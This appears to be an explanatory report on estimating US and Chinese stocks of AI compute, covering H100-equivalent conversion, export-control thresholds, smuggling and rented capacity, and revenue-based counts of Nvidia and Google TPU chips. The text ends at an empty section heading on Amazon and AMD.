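# Estimating national stocks of AI compute in the United States and China

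## What counts as a national stock of AI compute

AI compute is the capacity of specialized computer chips to do the arithmetic that artificial intelligence requires. A country's stock of AI compute is the combined capacity of all the AI chips it has on a given date. Governments want to know this figure because these chips are the most important physical input to building and running AI models, and because since October 2022 the United States has restricted which of them China may buy. No government or company publishes a full count, so analysts estimate it from sales reports, customs records, court cases, press investigations and satellite images.

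According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 was in the United States by October 2026 and about 10% was in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes open data on AI chips, calculates these shares from customs records and estimates of domestic production. It counts each chip toward the country where it is located. Under other reasonable definitions of a national stock, China's share ranges from about 5% to about 14%.

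### Chips, servers, clusters and data centers

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Others include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, and the Ascend chips from Huawei, the main Chinese designer. Customers buy a package that contains one or more dies, which are pieces of processed silicon, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them, which supply the dies with data.

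Most AI chip designers do not manufacture their own chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all of the world's AI chips, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the memory. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US controls restricted its access to TSMC. Because so few companies are involved, counting the chips is at least feasible. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's.

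Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e). Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022. A chip's value in H100e is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. This ratio doesn't account for memory or software.

A server is a computer that holds several AI chips alongside ordinary processors, and a rack is a cabinet, a little over two meters tall, that holds servers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes. A cluster is a set of servers linked so closely that they work as a single machine. Amazon, which builds clusters, says that training a leading model takes thousands of chips. A data center is the building or group of buildings that houses this equipment, together with its power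 supply and cooling. These distinctions matter for counting because the evidence comes at different levels. Nvidia reports revenue from chips, customs officers record servers, and satellite images show the cooling equipment outside a data center.

Companies use the chips for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained its model Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. Inference is running the finished model for users. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the operations used in training, but requests arrive continuously and increase with each new user. Many chips can be used for either purpose, so the size of a national stock does not show how much of it is used to build new models.

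### Stock and flow

A stock is the total at one date, while a flow is the amount a country adds during a period. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the worldwide flow has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months. At that rate, the latest year makes up 1 − 1/2.5 = 60% of everything ever sold, and the latest two years make up 84%. A total without a date is therefore close to useless. Comparing a Chinese figure for December 2025 with an American one for the following September can produce an error of a factor of two from the difference in dates alone.

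Fast growth is also why estimators seldom subtract retired chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the dataset behind many published totals, does not subtract them. Neither does *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count of Chinese chips by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. On the arithmetic above, only 16% of the world's stock is more than two years old, so retiring half of those chips would lower the total by 8%.

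The omission could matter somewhat more for China, since its purchases have grown less steadily. ChinaTalk's figures imply that chips China bought legally before the October 2023 controls account for roughly 220,000 of the country's 1.8 million or so H100e. If all of those chips had failed, the estimate of China's total would be about 14% too high, which is a small error compared with the uncertainty about smuggling. They have probably not all failed. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model that a developer trained on it, and chips no longer used for frontier training are still widely used for other work.

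Delivered chips may also not be running yet. Epoch AI counts a chip once it is ready for installation, but installation takes time, and some chips sit in warehouses waiting for a grid connection. The hardware stock is therefore an upper bound on the capacity in use on that date.

### Location, ownership and access

Suppose Oracle, a US cloud company, owns a cluster in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and rents it to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The chips count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership, and Chinese by access, meaning who uses them. This example is close to a real case. A ByteDance-Oracle cluster in Johor is the biggest variable in ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute Chinese companies use abroad, and *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) credits Oracle's dealings with ByteDance for Johor's rise to the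 world's second-largest AI hub.

Chinese customers can use chips located in third countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sells them computing power from chips in Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Providers have reason to keep ownership and use legally separate. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* describes Aolani Cloud, which has leased H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025 and says its customers have no claim to the chips.

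Distance does little to hinder such arrangements. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand words.

Location is usually the easiest of these facts to establish, because a large data center is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) uses satellite and drone images and company disclosures to estimate the compute at a site in Johor at 584,000 H100e in October 2026, but nobody outside the business knows who owns the chips.

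China's share of AI compute is much smaller when counted by ownership than by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Chinese companies with just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading US hyperscalers, the companies that build data centers on the largest scale. China's share is larger when counted by access than by ownership. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies hold at home or rent abroad a total of 2.8 million H100e, about 14% of a world total of 20 million.

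However, much of the gap between 5% and 10% comes from coverage rather than definitions. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at roughly 3% of the world's stock. It also leaves out chips from all Chinese designers except Huawei. The others had sold about 200,000 H100e by ChinaTalk's count, or another 1%. Adding both raises the share owned by Chinese companies to about 9%, nearly the same as the share located in China. The further increase to 14% does depend on the definition, because it consists of rented compute.

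The 72% figure for the United States is a share by location. Epoch AI also reports that five US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The two figures are similar but cover different sets of chips. Oracle's chips in Malaysia would count only toward the 71%, while SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, counts only toward the 72%.

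Chip ownership also does not show who builds the models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) states that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. For example, OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. For that reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats the compute developers use separately from the compute they own.

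Access is the hardest measure to add up across countries. Chinese and American companies could rent the same capacity in Malaysia, so counting what each country can access would count some chips twice. Location is the natural basis for a national stock because a chip is in only one country at a time and US hardware controls apply to shipments between countries.

### The accounting identity

One way to measure that stock would be to list every cluster in the country. For China the list is too short to trust. The Federal Reserve (2026), whose staff used Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems and because information about Chinese computing is so opaque. The alternative is to count chips by the channel through which China obtained them. ChinaTalk does this, and with a term for retirements the sum is:

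**China's compute = legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic production − retired chips**

**Separate line: compute that Chinese companies rent abroad**

Each term in the sum is a cumulative total up to the date of the estimate, measured in H100e. Legal imports are chips that foreign companies, mainly Nvidia and to a small extent AMD, sold to Chinese customers within the US rules of the time. Smuggled chips reached China in violation of those rules, often through a buyer in a permitted country. Domestic production is the output of Huawei and its smaller Chinese competitors. A complete estimate would also subtract any chips China exports.

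A national stock excludes compute rented abroad because those chips already count toward another country's stock. Access to rented chips also lasts only as long as the contract and the law allow, whereas a chip that China bought in 2023 is probably still there. In April 2026, according to Epoch AI, US rules still generally permitted Chinese customers to use chips in foreign data centers.

In mid-November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses chip exports, issued a rule to align its treatment of remote access with its controls on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). Overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, ABC News reports. The rule also requires new licenses for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and companies with pending sales have 90 days to obtain them, according to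 *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Such a rule can reduce the compute available to Chinese companies even if the chips stay where they are.

Including rented compute greatly changes a published total. It makes up about 1 million of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e. Epoch AI says that smuggled chips, at a median estimate of 660,000 H100e, make up roughly a third of China's compute, but it counts only compute inside China. The same chips would be less than a quarter of ChinaTalk's total.

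The American counterpart is shorter:

**US compute = chips delivered to sites in the United States − retired chips**

Companies in the United States can buy the best chips openly, so an estimate of the US stock needs no term for smuggling. Many of the largest buyers are listed companies that report their capital spending. An analyst can also estimate the US stock by subtracting sales to other countries from worldwide sales. Diversion to China distorts this estimate very little if the chips were outside the United States, both in fact and on paper, before they were diverted. The error then falls on the estimate for the declared buyer's country.

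### US controls and the chips they affected

A foreign chip in China counts as a legal import or as smuggled depending on its model and date of sale, because the United States has changed its restrictions several times.

| Date | Change | Nvidia chips affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Export controls begin | A100, H100 |
| October 2023 | Controls extended | A800, H800 |
| April 2025 | License requirement | H20 |
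| July 2025 | Restrictions lifted | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses | H200 |
| November 2026 | Nvidia announces a halt to licensed shipments | Hopper family, including H200 |

The changes for 2022 and 2023 come from ChinaTalk, those for 2025 from Epoch AI, and those for 2026 from Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The last entry is a decision by Nvidia, not by a government, and Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, did not explain it.

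Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market to stay within the export limits in force at the time. They are the easiest chips to classify, since nearly all of those in China were imported legally. An H100 in China was almost certainly smuggled, as was an H200 before January 2026. Since then, an H200 in a Chinese data center may have been either smuggled or legally imported, and the only way to tell is from the sale paperwork.

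## Converting different chips into one unit

Huawei's Ascend 910B does about a seventh as many operations per second as Nvidia's B300. To add up chips this different, analysts convert each fleet to H100e:

**H100e of a fleet = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)**

Dividing a chip's rated operations per second by Nvidia's rating for the H100 gives its value in H100 equivalents (H100e). Ten thousand B200s, at 4,500 trillion operations per second each, come to about 22,700 H100e. The H100 now serves mainly as a unit of comparison. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the chip had fallen below 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, while the B300 brought in the majority.

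The table also gives each chip's memory size and memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between the memory and the processor each second.

| Chip | 8-bit operations (trillion/s) | H100e | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Bandwidth relative to H100 | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 0.32 | 2.04 | 0.61 | 80 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 3.35 | 1.00 | 80 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 3.35 | 1.00 | 80 |
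| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 1.19 | 96 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 4.8 | 1.43 | 141 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 2.27 | 8.0 | 2.39 | 180 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 2.27 | 8.0 | 2.39 | 268 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 640 | 0.32 | 1.6 | 0.48 | 64 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,504 | 0.76 | 3.2 | 0.96 | 128 |
| Google TPU v7 | 4,614 | 2.33 | 7.4 | 2.20 | 192 |

Nvidia and Google publish ratings for their own chips. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a reference page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the memory of the newer Nvidia models. Huawei has sold the 910B in several speed grades, so its row in the table describes a typical version. The table omits Cambricon's Siyuan 590, the main Chinese rival to the Ascend, because its reported specifications vary too much, though most reports put its arithmetic speed close to the A100's, or about 0.3 H100e.

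Even a well-documented chip can have more than one conversion factor. Nvidia sells most of its B200s and B300s in racks of 72, and Epoch AI notes that the versions in those racks are rated 10% higher per chip. So 100,000 of these chips equal about 250,000 H100e if they are the rack versions and 227,000 if they are not. Epoch AI also counts H100s and H200s together because Nvidia does not report them separately. This doesn't affect a total in H100e, since the two chips have the same arithmetic rating, but it would affect a count by memory bandwidth, because an H200 has 43% more than an H100.

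### Number formats and sparse ratings

Computers store each number in a fixed quantity of bits. More bits give more precision but require more storage and processing. Epoch AI notes that AI developers have moved to lower-precision formats over time. According to Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers, a chip's operations per second usually double each time the number of bits halves. By this rule, a chip that does one quadrillion 16-bit operations per second can do two quadrillion 8-bit operations per second.

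A total in operations per second is therefore ambiguous until the format is known. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, describes Huawei clusters of 15,488 chips that scale to 120 exaflops (120 quintillion operations per second), or about 7,750 trillion operations per second per chip. If these are 8-bit operations, each chip is worth 3.9 H100e. If they are 4-bit operations, and the chip runs them twice as fast as 8-bit ones, as chips usually do, it is worth half as much.

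How some chips compare depends on the precision used to measure them. SemiAnalysis lists 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the B300 and 9,000 trillion for the B200, although the two have the same 8-bit rating. They count equally in H100-equivalents (H100e), but the B300 would count for 50% more in a unit based on 4-bit performance. Using that unit would raise the US total relative to China's, because developers in the United States can buy the B300 freely.

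The 8-bit ratings of the A100 and the Ascend 910 series are for integers, but training generally needs floating-point numbers, which can represent both very large and very small values. The H100 supports these at 8 bits and the older designs do not, so developers train on an Ascend 910C at 16 bits. The ratings of the 910C and the H100 both halve at 16 bits, so the 910C still counts as about 0.76 of an H100 that also trains at 16 bits. On paper, it counts as only 0.38 of an H100 that trains at 8 bits.

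Nvidia also publishes two ratings for the same number format. Its chips can skip part of the work if two of every four adjacent parameters are zero, and the "sparse" rating assumes that they are. The H100's sparse rating is 3,958 trillion operations per second, twice its "dense" rating of 1,979 trillion. Most models do not have zeros in this pattern, so analysts use dense ratings. Dividing another chip's sparse rating by the H100's dense rating will double that chip's apparent value.

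### The unit in US export rules

US export rules use a related measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP):

**TPP = dense operations per second, in trillions × number of bits per operation**

If a chip has ratings in several formats, its TPP is the highest product of speed and number of bits. For the H100, this is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, which leaves the product unchanged. The B200, for example, scores 36,000 at either 8 or 4 bits. The B300 scores 36,000 at 8 bits but 54,000 at 4 bits, so its TPP is 54,000.

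Since October 2023, US export controls have covered any data center chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. The A100 is just above that threshold, at 4,992. The controls also cover some weaker chips, depending on their performance per square millimeter of silicon. One cutoff for these chips is a TPP of 2,400, and Nvidia designed the H20 to score just below it, at 2,368.

TPP, like the H100e, leaves out memory, but US export rules have also restricted chips by memory bandwidth. When the US government imposed a license requirement on the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered chips matching the H20's memory bandwidth or its bandwidth to other chips. The January 2026 licensing policy limited TPP to below 21,000 and memory bandwidth to below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions and the B200 meets neither.

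### Why arithmetic limits training and memory limits writing

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chip performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter involved. It must also fetch those parameters from memory. Whether the arithmetic or the fetching takes longer depends on how many tokens the chip can process each time it fetches a parameter.

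In training, a chip uses each parameter it fetches on thousands of tokens at once, so it spends most of its time on arithmetic. Reading a user's prompt is similar, because all the tokens are available at the start. But the chip has to generate the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. Schreiber, writing for the German AI company Aleph Alpha, separates inference into these two stages, with arithmetic speed largely determining how fast a chip processes the prompt and memory bandwidth largely determining how fast it generates the answer.

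A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. To generate one token for one user, an H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to fetch the parameters from memory and 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It can therefore generate at most 48 tokens per second, and more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. An H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic capacity, but it fetches the parameters in 17.5 milliseconds and so can generate up to 57 tokens per second.

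Serving many users together changes the result because the chip can fetch each parameter once and use it for one token of every user's answer. On these ratings, an H100 needs about 295 simultaneous users before arithmetic takes as long as fetching. An H20 reaches that point at 37, and beyond it the H100 pulls ahead. The H100 also reads prompts much faster, taking 0.7 seconds at peak speed for a 10,000-token prompt, compared with 4.7 seconds for the H20.

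These simplified figures leave out the KV cache, the stored record of each conversation, which the chip must also fetch for every new token. Each user has a separate cache, so adding users does not reduce the cache data fetched per token. Long conversations therefore keep the chip short of bandwidth even when it serves many people, and they also fill up its memory.

Chip designers have found it easier to increase computing speed than memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing speed doubled about every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. Engineers call this gap the memory wall.

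### What the H20 does to China's total

The H20 is the most important case for China because the gap between its two ratings is so wide and because Nvidia sold so many there, about 1.5 million. In operations, they amount to

1.5 million × 296 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 224,000 H100e.

In memory bandwidth, the same chips match

1.5 million × 4.0 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1.8 million H100s.

The bandwidth figure for China's H20s is eight times their H100e value, and about as large as ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e for all the compute in China at the end of 2025. Using the bandwidth figure for the H20s and H100e values for every other chip raises China's total to about 3.4 million and its share of the world stock from 9% to about 16%.

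Converting every chip by bandwidth would change the values of the other chips too. The Ascend 910B would count for 50% more and the 910C for about 25% more, which would raise China's total. H200s would count for 43% more in both countries, and the rack versions of the B200 and B300 for about 6% less. Without a count of every model in each country, 16% is only a rough indication, but the H20s alone would move China's share by several percentage points.

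The 224,000 figure is closer for training a large model, but it may be too high, because a developer would have to connect more than six H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. The bandwidth figure is more informative for writing answers to users, though it doesn't account for the H20's slowness with long prompts.

### Units made for inference

Erich Grunewald, a researcher on AI chips and export controls, converts his forecast of the chips China will acquire in 2026 into B300 equivalents in two ways. The chips equal 320,000 B300s when measured by operations and 670,000 when measured by memory bandwidth, so the same forecast looks about twice as large by the second measure. Reporting both totals is honest and easy to check, but readers still have to decide how much weight to give each.

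The other approach is to combine several properties in one number. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index in November. The index compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by operations per second. Epoch AI built it because a new chip can improve inference far more than its operations per second would suggest, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

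Epoch AI then applied the index to its chip sales data and found that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold (Li 2026, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). In agentic inference, a model works through a long series of steps, such as writing and testing a program, instead of giving one answer. These growth rates imply that the average unit of 8-bit compute could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work at the end of the year as at the start.

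AI agents make unusual demands on hardware because their conversations are long and each step reuses most of the text before it. According to SemiAnalysis, this strains memory capacity and forces operators to move cached text efficiently between chips and into slower storage. Performance therefore depends partly on the whole system, so a table of individual chips doesn't fully capture it.

AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, replays the recorded work of real coding agents and measures how many a system can serve at once without missing targets for response time and writing speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives results that Nvidia published for the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each chip in a GB300 rack, the 72-chip version of the B300, served 57.5 agents, while each H200 served 1.4.

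Nvidia's comparison shows a 41-fold difference between the GB300 and the H200, though their ratings differ by a factor of only 2.5 in 8-bit operations and 1.7 in bandwidth. Memory probably explains some of the gap. A GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes that its chips can reach over fast links, compared with 1.1 terabytes in a standard server of eight H200s, and a large model takes up much of the smaller amount before it serves any users. The speed targets also matter, since a system gets no credit for agents that it serves slightly too slowly. Nvidia also chose to publish a comparison that favors its newest product. A factor of 41 is much too high for a general exchange rate between the two chips, but marketing probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

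Counting chips by memory bandwidth raises China's position relative to the United States, because the H20 has high bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. An index that also counts fast links between many chips may lower it, because such an index probably gives more weight to the newest Nvidia racks, which US rules keep out of China except through smuggling. A unit designed for inference therefore does not necessarily improve China's position.

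### Rated and achieved performance

All of these units start from peak ratings, which real workloads almost never reach. Well-tuned software typically gets 35 to 50% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed, and poorly tuned software as little as 10 to 20%. This share is one meaning of "utilization". If it is the same in both countries, it cancels out of the comparison, so a correction is necessary only if one country's chips fall further short of their ratings than the other's.

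AI software may run less efficiently on Chinese chips because most of it was written for Nvidia hardware. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that a model designed for one platform may not make full use of another until engineers change its configuration or code. Google has an interest in making this point because it sells a rival to Nvidia's chips, but Huawei faces the same problem. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) list more mature software as one aim of Huawei's chip roadmap, alongside faster chips and larger systems.

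The conversion also leaves out the speed of links between chips. Nvidia made the H800 by cutting the H100's connection to neighboring chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, but the H800 still counts as one full H100e. The slower connection reduces performance only a little for a model that fits on one chip and more for a training run spread over thousands, although skilled engineers can recover part of the loss by scheduling communication while the chips are calculating.

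The most useful measurements of Ascend chips in training come from Huawei. In May 2025 its researchers reported that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported about 39% on Nvidia H800s for its V3 model, which is similar in size and design. By those figures, an Ascend chip delivers about 77% as much of its rated performance as an H800 does. Part of the gap comes from the number format, since DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic at 8 bits but measured the result against the 16-bit peak. Huawei later said it had raised its figure to 41%, which would remove the gap.

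When generating text, however, the Ascend 910C appears to perform better than its H100e value suggests. Huawei and the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow reported in June 2025 that each 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second with DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek's own service averaged about 1,850 per H800. A 910C is worth only 76% of an H800 in H100e, but the two chips have nearly the same memory bandwidth, which in theory should determine how fast they generate text. The comparison somewhat favors Huawei because its figure comes from a tuned test, while DeepSeek's comes from a working service with uneven demand.

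The conversion ratio between two chips can also depend on how busy they are. TMTPost's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* ("Hardware 5.7 times apart, only 2.7 times apart in tests"), a contributed article from December 2026, compares two accelerator cards. The weaker card had 17.9% of the other's rated compute but 36.9% of its measured performance. The gap was 7% with eight users and 64% with 256. The article credits software for the weaker card performing better than its rating suggests. The pattern also fits a bottleneck that shifts from memory to arithmetic as the number of users grows, so a test with few users can make a weak chip look nearly equal to a strong one.

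None of these tests measures reliability over months of use. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia for training after persistent technical problems, while still using Ascend for inference. A chip that repeatedly interrupts a training run contributes less than a short speed test suggests, and none of the conversion factors in the table account for this.

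For training, the evidence would justify reducing the H100e value of Ascend chips by between 0 and about 25%, and by more where the alternative is an Nvidia chip running at 8 bits or where failures are frequent. For generating text, it does not support any reduction. If Ascend chips made up a third of China's stock, a 25% reduction in their H100e value would lower the national total by about 8%. Choosing a different unit for the H20 would change the total far more.

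## Counting AI chips from sales and prices

To apply these conversion factors, an analyst needs to know how many chips of each model exist, which chip designers rarely publish. But most designers report revenue every quarter, and the press usually reports chip prices, so the analyst can divide revenue by price to get a count. This method works best for Nvidia, which reports the most detail and sells the most AI chips.

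### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia divides its data center revenue into compute, which covers chips and the servers built around them, and networking, which covers the cables and switches that connect them. Compute revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. Epoch AI turns each quarter's revenue into chips with what amounts to this formula:

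**Chips of one model = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share of hardware revenue ÷ average price**

Nvidia's compute revenue includes software and cloud rentals, which Epoch AI excludes by estimating the share that comes from hardware. Software and cloud rentals brought in about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in compute revenue in 2024, so Epoch AI assumes a hardware share of 95 to 99%.

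Splitting the rest by model takes more judgment. Nvidia doesn't regularly break down its sales by chip, but its executives comment on them when they present quarterly results. Some of these comments are vague, such as the statement that H100 revenue was "much higher" than A100 revenue in the quarter ending in January 2023. Others give an approximate share. In the quarter ending in April 2025, the Blackwell generation (mainly the B200 and B300) made up nearly 70% of data center compute revenue, and most of the remainder came from the older Hopper generation (the H100, the H200 and their Chinese versions).

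Epoch AI takes prices from press reports and analysts' estimates, and uses a range for each chip:

| Chip | Period | Assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| B200 | 2024–2025 | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

The last step is to assign the chips to calendar quarters, because Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in late January, April, July and October. Epoch AI assumes that sales were constant within each fiscal quarter. For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025. At $37,000 each, near the middle of the B200's price range, that is about 297,000 chips. Two of the three months were in 2024, so about 198,000 of the chips count toward the last calendar quarter of 2024. Epoch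 AI's table lists 201,000.

Nvidia sells some of its chips inside complete servers, so dividing its revenue by the price of a bare chip overstates the number sold. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone. The overcount is smaller than 38% because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers. A 2023 estimate put Nvidia's own servers at 20% of its data center revenue, which would put parts other than GPUs at less than 10% of that revenue. Epoch AI sets its price ranges wide enough to allow for this share rather than calculating it separately.

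Blackwell chips are harder to price because most customers buy them in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis puts a B200 rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while HSBC analysts put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Some of that money counts as networking revenue, so the compute revenue per chip is lower. Epoch AI widened a narrower range to get $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

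### Checking the count against Nvidia's disclosures

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion, excluding China. That implies an average price of $25,000. Epoch AI, which breaks down Nvidia's revenue by chip type, estimates that the same chips brought in about $126 billion. Dividing that revenue by a price of about $30,000 gives 4.2 million chips, close to Huang's count. Dividing it by $25,000 gives 5 million, and rounding is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

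So the average price was probably above $25,000, or some of the $126 billion came from other products. Servers could account for part of it. So could the L40, a lesser data center chip whose sales Epoch AI treats as zero. But one analyst forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023. Huang's $100 billion may also be heavily rounded.

Epoch AI's full model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips through October 2025. Epoch AI reasonably used Huang's count to help choose its prices, so the estimate's agreement with Nvidia's figure doesn't independently test the model. According to its changelog, Epoch AI fixed a bug in January 2026 that had made the model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. The lower prices pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total barely changed.

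The model does worse on Blackwell, which is a better test. Huang's presentation showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, but it counted the two dies in each package separately, so the usual count is 3 million. The model gives 2.54 million (1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s), which is 15% too low. Rounding probably doesn't explain the gap, because 2.54 million packages contain only about 5.1 million dies, and the head of a listed company would be more likely to round down than up.

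One possible cause is that the model assigns some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, which would fit with its slightly high Hopper count. The model may also underestimate sales of the cheaper Blackwell versions, such as standalone B200s and the weaker B100. Or its assumed prices may all be too high, which could explain the gap on its own. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, the 2.54 million chips would have brought in about $100 billion. The same revenue spread over 3 million chips comes to about $33,000 each, which is at the bottom of the B200's range but in line with another HSBC estimate of $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU.

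The 460,000 missing chips would equal about 1.15 million H100e at the rack versions' conversion rate, or roughly 6% of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The total would be lower if many of the chips were B100s.

### Google's chips, which have no public price

Google designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, which handles the detailed design and has TSMC manufacture them. Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it buys or at what price, so Epoch AI estimates how much Google pays Broadcom in total and what each chip costs.

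Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI semiconductor revenue for fiscal 2024 and said that custom AI processors made up roughly 65 to 70% of it, or about $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The main customers for these processors were Google and Meta. Meta had to disclose that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom, because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting that amount leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. The same approach gives about $12 billion for Google in 2025.

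For the price, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and then applies Broadcom's estimated profit margin:

**Price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)**

Epoch AI puts the margin at around 60%, with a plausible range of 50 to 65%. A TPU v7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60% margin, and for $10,000 to $14,300 across the range. The estimated number of chips is inversely proportional to the price. Outside estimates of the v7's price run from $8,000 to $13,000, so they don't settle what the margin is.

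The mix of models matters even more for the amount of compute. With $12 billion, Google could buy either 2.9 million v6e chips at $4,100 each, equivalent to about 2.7 million H100e, or 2 million v5p chips at $6,000 each, equivalent to only about 0.9 million H100e. Google doesn't disclose the mix, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts to estimate it. In January 2026, expert feedback led Epoch AI to assume that production switches faster from one generation to the next. Together with lower margins, this change raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5% but their compute by 36%.

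Epoch AI handles these uncertain inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each input and calculates the number of chips, producing a range of results. The median estimates in its January 2026 table add up to about 3.3 million TPUs between late 2022 and the end of 2024, or about 0.9 million H100e. Nvidia sold nearly three times as much compute in H100s and H200s in 2024 alone.

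Separating Google from Broadcom's other customers has since become harder, because subtracting a single disclosed payment from Meta is no longer enough. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has started shipping a chip for OpenAI. The company's AI semiconductor revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of fiscal 2024, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026).

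### Amazon and AMD

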